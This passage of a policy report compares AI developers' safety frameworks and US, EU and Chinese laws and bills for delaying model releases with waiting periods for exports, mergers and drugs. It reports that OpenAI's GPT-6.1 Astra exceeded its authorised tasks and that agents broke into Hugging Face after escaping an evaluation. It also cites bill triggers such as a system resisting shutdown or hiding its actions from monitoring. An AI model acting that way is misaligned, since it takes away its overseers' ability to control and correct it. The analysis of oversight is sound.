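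Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, also dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause development if the company could not make a more capable model safe enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

If Anthropic is a year ahead, it can pause for three months and still be first to the next level, so the dangerous model reaches the world three months later. If a rival is two weeks behind, the same pause delays the danger by only two weeks and then puts a company that may be less careful in the lead. A promise to pause regardless of what others do could therefore make the world less safe, and it has little value if the company would be foolish to keep it.

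Anthropic's condition causes a problem if every company adopts it. Suppose the invented company Northlight and a rival have equally dangerous models, and both follow the condition. Neither has a lead, so neither pauses, although both might prefer a joint pause. The condition therefore gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. And Northlight would have to estimate its lead while knowing little about its rival's unannounced models.

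OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition, but a narrower one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The exception would not apply if a rival were only close to building such a system. A system that qualifies may be unreleased, though, in which case outsiders could not examine it.

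### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. SaferAI based its 65 criteria on established risk-management practice in safety-critical industries and divided them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. It gave each framework a percentage score for how fully it met the criteria.

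The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%, so a few careless companies cannot fully explain the low scores. Nearly all the frameworks failed to state in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, to specify capability thresholds for pausing development, or to look systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

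The first two gaps closely match what was missing in the Astra decisions. OpenAI had a written rule for halting development, but it had no risk tolerance and so no fixed point at which safeguards became sufficient. The third gap fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well, since OpenAI had named the kind of ability involved but was not monitoring all the runs in which agents could use tools.

The percentages themselves deserve less weight. They depend on how the assessors chose and scored the criteria, and another group could reasonably have weighted governance differently. They also measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would add nothing to its score, because no written commitment required it, while a company would still get credit for a strict rule that it later reinterpreted. The assessment also came out before Anthropic rewrote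 its policy in February.

### Why let companies decide at all?

The best argument for company thresholds is that the developer finds out first. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra within days of getting new test results. A government office would have needed access to the model, a secure place to run it and people who knew how to draw out its full capabilities. A developer can also act during training, whereas the US government's 30-day review covers models that are about to go to outside partners. Such a review would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. A classified hacking benchmark would not have caught the faults in GPT-6.1 either.

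These advantages help the company find the danger and respond to it quickly, but they are much weaker reasons for letting the company decide when the danger has passed. By then speed matters less, and the company has a large financial interest in the answer. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome, but not how often it will.

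A company can also change the test. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked category, but it had introduced those specific criteria in the same revision. In August 2026, while Astra was still under assessment, OpenAI announced that it would again change the framework, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described as the document used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to ship.

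Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks. A framework frozen in 2025 would have given no useful guidance on agents that attack other companies during a test, and OpenAI's August changes tightened its security. The problem is changing or completing the rules while a particular model is being assessed. A company could easily avoid this by stating which version applies before it starts testing, publishing the pass mark before the results, and ensuring that any amendments that loosen the rules apply only to later models.

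That would still put careful companies at a commercial disadvantage. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that, to prevent this, OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds that all leading developers would share. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold, starting with proof that it can monitor its models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI's own results suggest that this would be difficult, since GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was in some respects harder still.

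## Laws and bills that would let a government block or delay a release

A company's safety framework binds it only as far as its leaders allow. A law could take the decision to release a model away from them, but by December 2026 few laws did. The European Union's AI Act lets officials restrict a model because it is dangerous. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they launch a chatbot, though the assessment mostly concerns the content of the chatbot's answers. California and New York require only documents. Bills in the US Congress would let federal officials stop a release, but none had passed. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

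### Computation as a trigger threshold

Most of these laws and bills identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

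This measure is very useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, which nobody can do with the classified hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues that computation can screen models for risk but does not define it. A developer can plan a training run that stops just short of the threshold. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, and a little extra training afterwards can add skills. A badly run project can also cross the threshold and still produce a mediocre model.

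The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), partly addresses this by counting later training as well as the original run. Northlight, the invented company from the first section, would cross the threshold if it trained Heron with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then added 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The bill accounts less well for better algorithms, because the Commerce Department official who must consider them when reviewing the threshold can only raise it. If Northlight learned to build Heron's equal with a fifth of the computation, the threshold would have to be lowered to cover the new model. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model below it.

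### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

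The developer can rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with the notification that show that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Suppose Northlight uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is no better than those its rivals sold three years earlier. It could send the Commission test results showing this. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

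Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. It does not require permission to launch, so a developer that believes it has met these duties can release its model when it chooses.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93, which lets it ask a developer to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

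The article requires only that a restriction or withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. Oddly, it sets a stricter condition for the much milder step of requiring a developer to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can take only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no maximum length for either a restriction or a withdrawal, and no test for letting the model back on the market. The Commission can accept a developer's commitments, make them binding and close the case, so the two sides would probably negotiate the clearance, much as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did over Fable 5. The developer has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

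The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to a rule about launches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, including measurable tiers of capability, and may put a model on the market only if they judge its risk acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, limit the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again.

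So the Code provides for a delay that lasts as long as the repairs take. But the developer both writes and applies the criteria, which is the weakness that OpenAI's handling of Astra exposed. The Commission's AI Office receives a report on the model by the time of launch, or in some cases up to 15 business days later, so it may learn why the developer thought the model was safe only once customers are using it. The main advantage over a purely private framework is that the Commission can disagree afterwards and use Article 93.

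### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law gives no official the power to stop a release.

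The law could still make a company's own promise enforceable. If a developer releases a model under conditions its framework rules out, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. This would matter more if the maximum penalty were larger than $1 million per violation, which is very little to a company of this size, and if the frameworks were more precise. A developer whose framework calls for "sufficient" safeguards can usually argue that it had them.

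New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, the year before. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill with text modelled on SB 53. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee developers, but it does not let the state block or delay a release.

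Other states are legislating too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, a few weeks before the main federal proposal appeared. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that, by Keith's account, would require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. These requirements would not stop a launch.

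### The federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft as a way to collect comments before a formal bill. De Mooy summarises its approach to frontier models as transparency, independent audits and security testing. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objects to blocking state laws for that long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

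On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office presents as part of that wider framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Most of the bill resembles SB 53, but with more outside checking. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety work at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

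A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do about the findings, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The bill sets penalties for failing to respond or for misleading anyone, but apparently not for rejecting the advice. Northlight could read that Heron's risks outweighed its benefits, reply that it disagreed, and launch. If the verifier believed the risk was imminent, its remaining option would be to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

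### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 of the bill is the most complete American attempt to create a legal power to delay a model. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out serious acts such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

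The word "imminent" limits the Secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself could be years away. A Secretary who took the definition literally could act against almost any model with a material chance of causing such a disaster. A court might read the word more narrowly, but the sponsors could easily settle the question by specifying how soon the harm must be expected.

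The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts, without any technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A final order would need a written finding with reasons.

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on Northlight on 1 March. Northlight has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it makes the request on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued on 14 April would run until 13 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point.

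If a provisional order expires before the Secretary decides, the developer can release the model. If the Secretary had still not decided by 15 April, the restriction on Heron would end, because Commerce cannot issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided. Commerce also could not issue another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. Section 8 comes close to De Mooy's proposal that release should be the default whenever a review runs out of time, and that a government wanting to continue a restriction should have to name its legal authority and its reasons.

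The bill also handles clearance better than any of the 2026 cases. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria, and would have 14 days to answer an application to lift it. But the Secretary would write the criteria separately for each order, so a developer could not know them before receiving one. The bill also gives the Secretary a perverse incentive not to publish methods for judging these risks, because Commerce would have to apply any published methods in a technical assessment before making a finding, but would have no such duty if there were none.

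If the bill had applied to the Fable 5 order, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic on the first day what would end the suspension, and to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Anthropic could have demanded the evidence at a hearing where the government bore the burden of proof. But the hearing officer would have worked for the Secretary who issued the order, and until the order became final, Anthropic could have challenged it in court only on constitutional grounds. The actual shutdown lasted 19 days. A provisional order under the bill could last 45 days and then lapse without any court considering whether it was justified. The bill also does not require Commerce to publish provisional orders.

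The bill would have only partly supported Anthropic's defence that other public models could find the same flaws. It counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate clause excludes information that is already public only if that information can be found somewhere other than a foundation model. The government could cite that clause as evidence that Congress did not want a company to excuse its own model by pointing to another company's.

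The federal district court in Washington could review final orders and set aside any that were arbitrary or unlawful. Suing would not suspend an order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably wrote this in response to the export order. An administration could still get around it by giving a different ground. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models. A court would then have to decide how much of the real reason was catastrophic risk.

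The bill is less useful once a developer has released a model's weights. An order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded Heron could keep using it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. The original bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, including any requirement to obtain outside certification before releasing a model. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade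 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which adds that the full new text was not yet public. A state could then try to set up its own approval system for models. If the old Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also from July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. It covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million at current cloud prices and that are run by companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, a system would need more computation to reach the $100 million threshold, unless the department adjusted it in its annual review.

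The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". These include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursuing goals that nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The bill would not have applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because people might misuse it. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised tasks is closer to what the bill covers, but OpenAI saw this in tests, and the bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing".

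That exclusion makes sense for laboratory tests, because developers should not fear a shutdown order for discovering bad behaviour. But it could wrongly prevent an order in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began as an OpenAI evaluation. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that it was still running some other kind of structured test, a phrase the bill does not define.

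An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no maximum length and no test for lifting an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused and the system stays off, the reverse of what would happen under the FRONTIER Act. But the company can get to court much sooner, since it can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order at any time in the first 60 days.

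In its August article on licensing, the Center for American Progress called these two bills early attempts to create the temporary power it thinks Congress may need to grant. It wanted any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the order. Neither bill includes an override. The FRONTIER Act also delays the company's access to the courts, and Lieu's bill gives judges no standard for deciding when an order should end.

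### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) is the only one of these federal bills that would require a test before every release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gave the department any materials it needed, including the model's weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

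The bill defines deployment broadly, as any access outside the developer's custody, so it would apply to trusted partners as well as the public. It expressly includes open-source release. Timing matters most for open weights, and under this bill they would at least be examined while the developer could still decide not to release them.

But the bill only requires developers to participate in testing, and a model doesn't have to pass. The department would try to break the model's safeguards, estimate how likely the model was to escape control or become a weapon, and give the developer a formal report. Northlight could still release Heron even if it failed every test.

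The bill might be stronger in practice than this suggests. It does not specify when a developer has finished taking part, or how long testing may last. If the department kept asking for more data, Northlight could not be sure that it was complying, and would risk a large daily fine by launching. Officials could therefore delay a model indefinitely without having to call it dangerous. The bill has no appeal procedure of its own, so Northlight would have to rely on general administrative law.

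The sponsors intended the programme mainly to collect evidence. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence this way is a reasonable way to learn what a pass mark should be, but it is an odd reason to make deployment illegal in the meantime without setting a time limit on the tests. The Senate had not passed the bill by December 2026.

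### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before launch for AI services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company tests its service and files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests before accepting the filing. The rules do not cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

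A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, sets the pass marks. A national standard has since replaced it in largely similar form.

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
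| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

These tests mostly check the content of a model's answers rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with threats to "core socialist values" such as inciting subversion, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A model that could break into a hardened browser might easily pass if it gave acceptable answers about politics, and a much weaker model could fail for discussing a politically sensitive historical event.

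Still, a developer can see from these numbers what result it needs, which none of the Western rules make clear. The last row is particularly sensible, because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Regulators elsewhere could also set numerical pass marks, but with different figures. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased text but would be reckless for instructions on growing a pathogen.

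The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator and have no appeal procedure of their own, so a company whose filing stalls has to keep waiting.

### The instruments compared

The table shows the status of these laws and bills in December 2026. It leaves out the Great American AI Act because the sponsors carried its approach to frontier models into the FRONTIER Act.

| Instrument and status | What triggers it | Longest hold | What clears the model | At expiry | Who reviews the decision |
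|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Systemic-risk model, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; restriction "necessary and appropriate" | No limit | No fixed test; the Commission can accept binding commitments | No expiry | EU courts |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Systemic-risk model whose developer signed | Until the developer judges the risk acceptable | The developer's own criteria | No expiry | AI Office, usually from launch |
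| California SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cannot hold a model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cannot hold a model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | More than 10²⁶ operations and imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90-day periods without limit | Criteria stated in the order, or the risk has gone | Model is free | Commerce hearing; a court only after a final order |
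| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Training cost above $100 million and a covered incident | No limit | No test | No expiry; an unanswered request counts as refused | Homeland Security, federal appeals court |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | No limit | Taking part in testing, whatever the result | No expiry | No procedure of its own |
| China's Interim Measures, in force | Public service able to influence opinion | No limit | Content tests with numerical pass marks, and an accepted filing | Stays blocked | No procedure of their own |

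## Fixed waiting periods in other fields

Governments and companies already hold back many other things for a set period. Several of these regimes specify what happens if the period ends without a decision, which Executive Order 14409 left open. Their defaults differ, and the reasons for them help show which default would suit an AI model.

### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes up to 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because criminals and hostile governments could use it to hide their communications.

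The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) tied export rules to key length. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. A company could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if it committed to key recovery, a design that lets officials with legal authority read the data without the user's cooperation. The company had to meet agreed milestones to renew this permission every six months. Stronger products without key recovery needed a licence, which officials considered case by case.

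A company could look up its product's key length on a specification sheet and know which export rules applied, but the limits went out of date quickly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. That December, the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to stop controlling products with keys of 56 bits or less and set a limit of 64 bits for mass-market products. In January 2000 the US government dropped the upper limit for most exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies could now send encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries 30 days after submitting it for technical review.

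A version of that wait remains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the current rules on exporting without a licence. Companies can classify many ordinary products themselves and ship them immediately. The 30-day wait applies to more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, some code-breaking tools, and encryption products "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" computer networks. The 30 days start when the bureau's online system registers the company's complete request. If the bureau has not objected by the end of that period, the company may ship to the customers the licence exception covers. But it can supply most customers in certain countries, mainly allies, as soon as it files the request.

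The bureau can take longer than 30 days. It can place a request on "hold without action" if it needs more information, or for any other reason necessary for an accurate classification, and days on hold do not count toward the 30. The rules set no limit on how long a hold can last. The bureau can also revoke the permission later, without notice, to protect national security or foreign policy.

In its first eight and a half months, the 2000 review process handled 680 requests covering strong encryption. Over the whole fiscal year, the government processed 37% fewer encryption licence applications, a fall the Bureau of Export Administration attributed largely to the new exception. Companies that still need an ordinary export licence generally wait longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days in 2025 for licences of all kinds, against a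 statutory benchmark of 90. The default at expiry probably explains only part of the longer wait, because officials often have to investigate a particular buyer for a licence application.

### Merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires large companies that want to merge in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The requirement depends mainly on the value of the deal. The commission adjusts the threshold each year, and it was $126.4 million for most of the 2025 fiscal year. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*, forbids the companies to complete a covered deal until they have filed and the waiting period has expired.

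The standard wait is 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. The wait starts when the agencies have received complete filings. Under federal regulations, even a filing in the wrong format is deficient. Companies and officials disagree about how much a complete filing should contain. The agencies introduced a much more demanding form in February 2025, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later.

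Before the 30 days are up, the agency reviewing the deal can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, so the length of the extension depends largely on how fast they produce the material. The agencies reveal little about how these investigations end. According to *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026), by the law firm Akin, formal agency statements covered only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

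When the waiting period ends, the companies can close the deal. If the government still objects, it has to ask a court to stop them, and it can also sue after the deal has closed.

Very few deals get that far. The Federal Trade Commission reports that companies notified the agencies of 2,006 deals in the 2025 fiscal year. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026) counts 18 enforcement actions and 41 second requests, the latter about 2.1% of the deals in which the agencies could have made one. The agencies also ended the wait early for 265 deals. Merger officials can spend most of their time on a few difficult cases because the others go ahead without anyone having to approve them.

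### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets it review deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, as well as some smaller investments in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties to some deals, mainly ones involving critical technology or a foreign government, must file at least 30 days before closing.

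The parties can begin with a declaration, a short form that the committee has 30 days to assess, or submit a full notice. Once the committee accepts the notice as complete, it has 45 days to review the deal and, if concerns remain, another 45 to investigate. It can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide whether to block it. The longest route from an accepted notice to a presidential decision therefore takes 120 days on paper.

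The review can take longer because the parties can, with the committee's consent, withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the review period. This happened with about one in five notices in 2023. Nippon Steel did it in September 2024 while trying to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked that purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it in June after a new review, subject to conditions. A company that refuses to refile can insist on a decision by the deadline, but it may well be turned down.

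Under this system, a deal isn't cleared just because the committee hasn't objected. After a declaration, the committee may tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form. They can generally close anyway, but without the "safe harbour" that normally protects a cleared deal from being reopened. A buyer that never files takes the same risk. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without CFIUS approval. The committee later pressed it to sell, and it sold in 2020.

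### New drugs

Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must show from clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. The Act gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, or longer if the applicant agrees. In practice, the agency works towards goals it negotiates with industry in return for fees. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Both periods start 60 days after submission, once the agency has checked that the application is complete enough to review. The FDA can add three months if the company submits a major amendment.

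If the FDA misses its date, the drug stays unapproved, because the goals govern only how quickly the agency works and the statute still bans the sale of unapproved drugs. In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that the agency's workload would make it miss the date for a drug to treat attacks of swelling. KalVista could not start selling the drug until the FDA approved it in early July.

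Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Later that year, Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

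Kelsey's case is a good argument against treating every pause in a review deadline as an abuse, and equally against relying on such deadlines, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. After 1962, a reviewer with doubts no longer needed to find something missing from the application to hold up a drug.

Deadlines can affect the quality of a decision even when missing them doesn't lead to automatic approval. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers may have hurried to meet a date that had no legal effect on the drug.

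### Software flaws

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to release a patch after the team reports a flaw. If the maker releases one in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if a patch is about to appear. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

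Here the waiting period puts pressure on the organisation that must make the repair, whereas a drug or merger deadline puts pressure on the officials who must decide. Software makers seem to respond to this pressure. Project Zero reported that they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But the deadline was 90 days throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why repairs got faster.

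Ashish Arora and colleagues provided better evidence in a 2010 article in *Information Systems Research*, which compared how quickly software makers released patches before and after flaws became public. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They measured the effect of actual disclosure, but a credible threat of it probably helps too. A threat will help less when the maker lacks people rather than motivation, as with the volunteer maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports from Project Glasswing.

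### The five clocks compared

| Regime | Trigger | Start of the clock | Length | Grounds for extension | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Listed types of product | Complete request registered | 30 days | More information, or an accurate classification | Company may ship |
| Mergers | Mainly the value of the deal | Complete filings received | 30 days, usually | Second request | Companies may close |
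| Foreign investment | Foreign control, or a stake in a sensitive business | Notice accepted | 45 days, then 45 more, then 15 for the president | Extraordinary circumstances (15 days) | No automatic clearance; parties may usually close at their own risk |
| New drugs | Any new drug | 60 days after submission, for drugs with a new ingredient | Six or ten months | Major amendment (three months) | Drug stays blocked |
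| Software flaws | Project Zero reports a flaw | Day of the report | 90 days, then 30 for users to install a patch | Patch due within 14 days | Team publishes the details |

### Why silence frees a merger but not a drug

Part of the explanation is how often the mergers and drugs under review turn out to be harmful. About 98% of the mergers in the 2025 figures went ahead without a second request. If the agencies' silence blocked a deal, a staff shortage would delay hundreds of harmless mergers. Drug applications are far fewer, and many promising drugs turn out in trials not to work or to have serious side effects.

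The harms also differ in how reversible they are. A bad merger usually raises prices over months or years. A court can later order the company to sell what it bought, although separating combined businesses is difficult. An unsafe drug can kill people before doctors notice a pattern. The FDA can then withdraw the drug, but that doesn't help the patients it has already harmed.

Patients may also die waiting for a drug that works because it is blocked until the FDA approves it, and they are harder to identify than people injured by a bad drug. The FDA tries to limit this harm by setting a shorter review goal for priority drugs, but those drugs stay off the market if the goal passes without approval.

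The right default also depends on who has the evidence. A drug company designs and pays for the trials, and nobody else can easily repeat them. If silence meant approval, a company with weak results could send in a confusing application and hope that the reviewers ran out of time. With a blocking default, the company has to fill any gap in its evidence before it can sell the drug. Merger officials depend less on the companies because they can question customers and competitors. They can also use a second request to get internal documents, and the waiting period cannot end while the companies withhold them. That makes it much safer to let a merger proceed by default.

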